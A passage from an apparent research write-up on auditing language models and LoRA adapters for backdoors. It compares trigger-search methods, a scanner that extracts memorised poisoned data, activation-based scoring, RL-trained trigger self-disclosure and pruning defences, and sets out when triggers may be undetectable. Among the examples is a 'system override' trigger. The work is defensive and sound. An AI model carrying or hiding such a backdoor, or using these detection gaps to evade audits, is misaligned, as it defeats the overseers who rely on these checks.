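Lelle tested a small search on six LoRA adapters, three poisoned and three clean, and it separated the two groups perfectly. The search started with 64 random six-token phrases and improved them in four rounds, changing one position at a time and using a subset of 256 tokens. Lelle describes this as the easiest case, with fully effective backdoors, but each poisoned adapter had only 15 poisoned examples, which gave 31 percent success in the main experiment. The test is too small to show how the search would do on other triggers.

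Another approach is to extract training data from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which generates text from the suspect model and searches it for memorised poisoned examples. The scanner then collects recurring strings and ranks them by their effects on the model's outputs and attention. For backdoors with a fixed output, it flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models whose payload was insecure code. Khilar reports that the scan uses 510 settings for generating text, so it takes far more compute than a single pass through the weights.

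This method depends on the model repeating something close to its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor whose trigger was obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A score that compares activations across models ranked the text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so an auditor would still have had to recognise it as a clue.

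*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to propose its own trigger. The prompt contains an explanation of backdoors, a request the model should refuse, and a question about which hidden phrase might make it comply. The prompt differs for most types of attack, so the auditor has to suspect a particular type of payload or try several. The auditor also has to train the suspect model further, which takes more compute than running it.

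A search can sometimes succeed without the exact trigger, but an auditor can't rely on this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This fits Lelle's RFC adapters, but the adapters trained on the "system override" phrase reacted only to close variants.

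There may also be triggers that no practical search can find. Finding a working trigger reveals the backdoor, so when Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem rules out efficient detection, it also rules out efficient search. But Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that an auditor could in principle reconstruct any trigger rule a model learned from poisoned examples, because a rule too hard to learn couldn't have entered the model that way. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who writes values directly into A.

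Once a search has produced a candidate phrase, the auditor can check it with only a few dozen prompts, running each with and without the phrase and comparing the answers. Recording A·h during the same runs also shows at which sites the phrase changes A·h, and therefore which input directions to examine or remove.
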